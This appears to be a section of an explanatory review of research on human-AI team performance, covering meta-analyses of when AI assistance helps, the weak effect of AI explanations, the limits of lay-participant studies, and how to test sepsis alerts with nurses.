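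### What the pooled results add

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It expressed each result as a standardised difference, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread among participants. On this scale, people with AI help did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

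Neither showing the AI's explanations nor showing its confidence made a significant difference. It mattered much more whether the people or the AI were more accurate alone. People and the AI together beat both by 0.46 when the people were better, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

One experiment in the analysis shows this pattern in two tasks with the same design and equally accurate AIs. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This fits the explanation based on the effort of checking, because someone who knows birds can quickly see that an answer is wrong.

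In a newer synthesis, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI help again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (by 0.35). This time, the improvement over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations.

This finding doesn't establish that the explanations caused the improvement. The researchers call the comparison exploratory, and experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways, such as using a better AI. The improvement is also measured against people working alone, so it grows whenever people follow a superior AI more often. The researchers report no similar link between explanations and outperforming whichever is better alone, the person or the AI. They also excluded simple predictive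 models, so the analysis is more relevant to a chatbot that suggests a diagnosis than to a sepsis score.

### What lay participants can't show about professionals

Most of these experiments tested people who don't do the task for a living. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI at the right times, and 20 of them used novices. The features these studies tested, including explanations, had positive effects in seven studies, negative effects in five and no clear effect in six.

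Laboratory tasks are good for testing a mechanism. The maze experiments are convincing partly because nobody needed special knowledge, so the researchers could change the effort of checking and little else. But for the same reason, they can't show how a nurse with 20 years' experience would respond to a score that contradicts what she sees at the bedside. She may spot errors that a lay participant would miss, or trust her own judgment so much that she rejects good advice. In *AutoAnalysis*, people recruited through online work sites benefited less from AI than other participants did, which is another reason not to assume that results from such recruits apply to other users.

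There are fewer studies of professionals, and their results are not clearly better. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the prediction. The last increase was not statistically significant. Neither this test nor the trial with the biased model involved real patients waiting for treatment.

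Professionals also have options that most experiments leave out. A nurse who doubts a sepsis score can repeat a blood test, ask a colleague or come back in half an hour. An explanation that doesn't change her first judgment might still prompt her to order the right test, but an experiment that only let her accept or reject the score would miss this benefit.

Working with the same model for months may also change how people use it. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) identified ten studies that gave participants feedback on their performance during the main task. A nurse sometimes learns within days whether a patient had sepsis, so she may discover which alerts to doubt, whether or not they come with explanations. But she is less likely to hear about a patient she sent to another ward, so she may learn the wrong lesson from the cases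 she does hear about.

After testing its nurses on past patients, a hospital can introduce the information on randomly chosen wards to see whether nurses use it under real conditions and whether patients get treatment sooner. This trial would be a slow way to measure how many missed cases nurses catch. At Michigan's rate of 16 missed sepsis cases per 1,000 patients, a ward that admits 100 patients a month would have one or two missed cases a month, while the test on past patients could include 40 in an afternoon.
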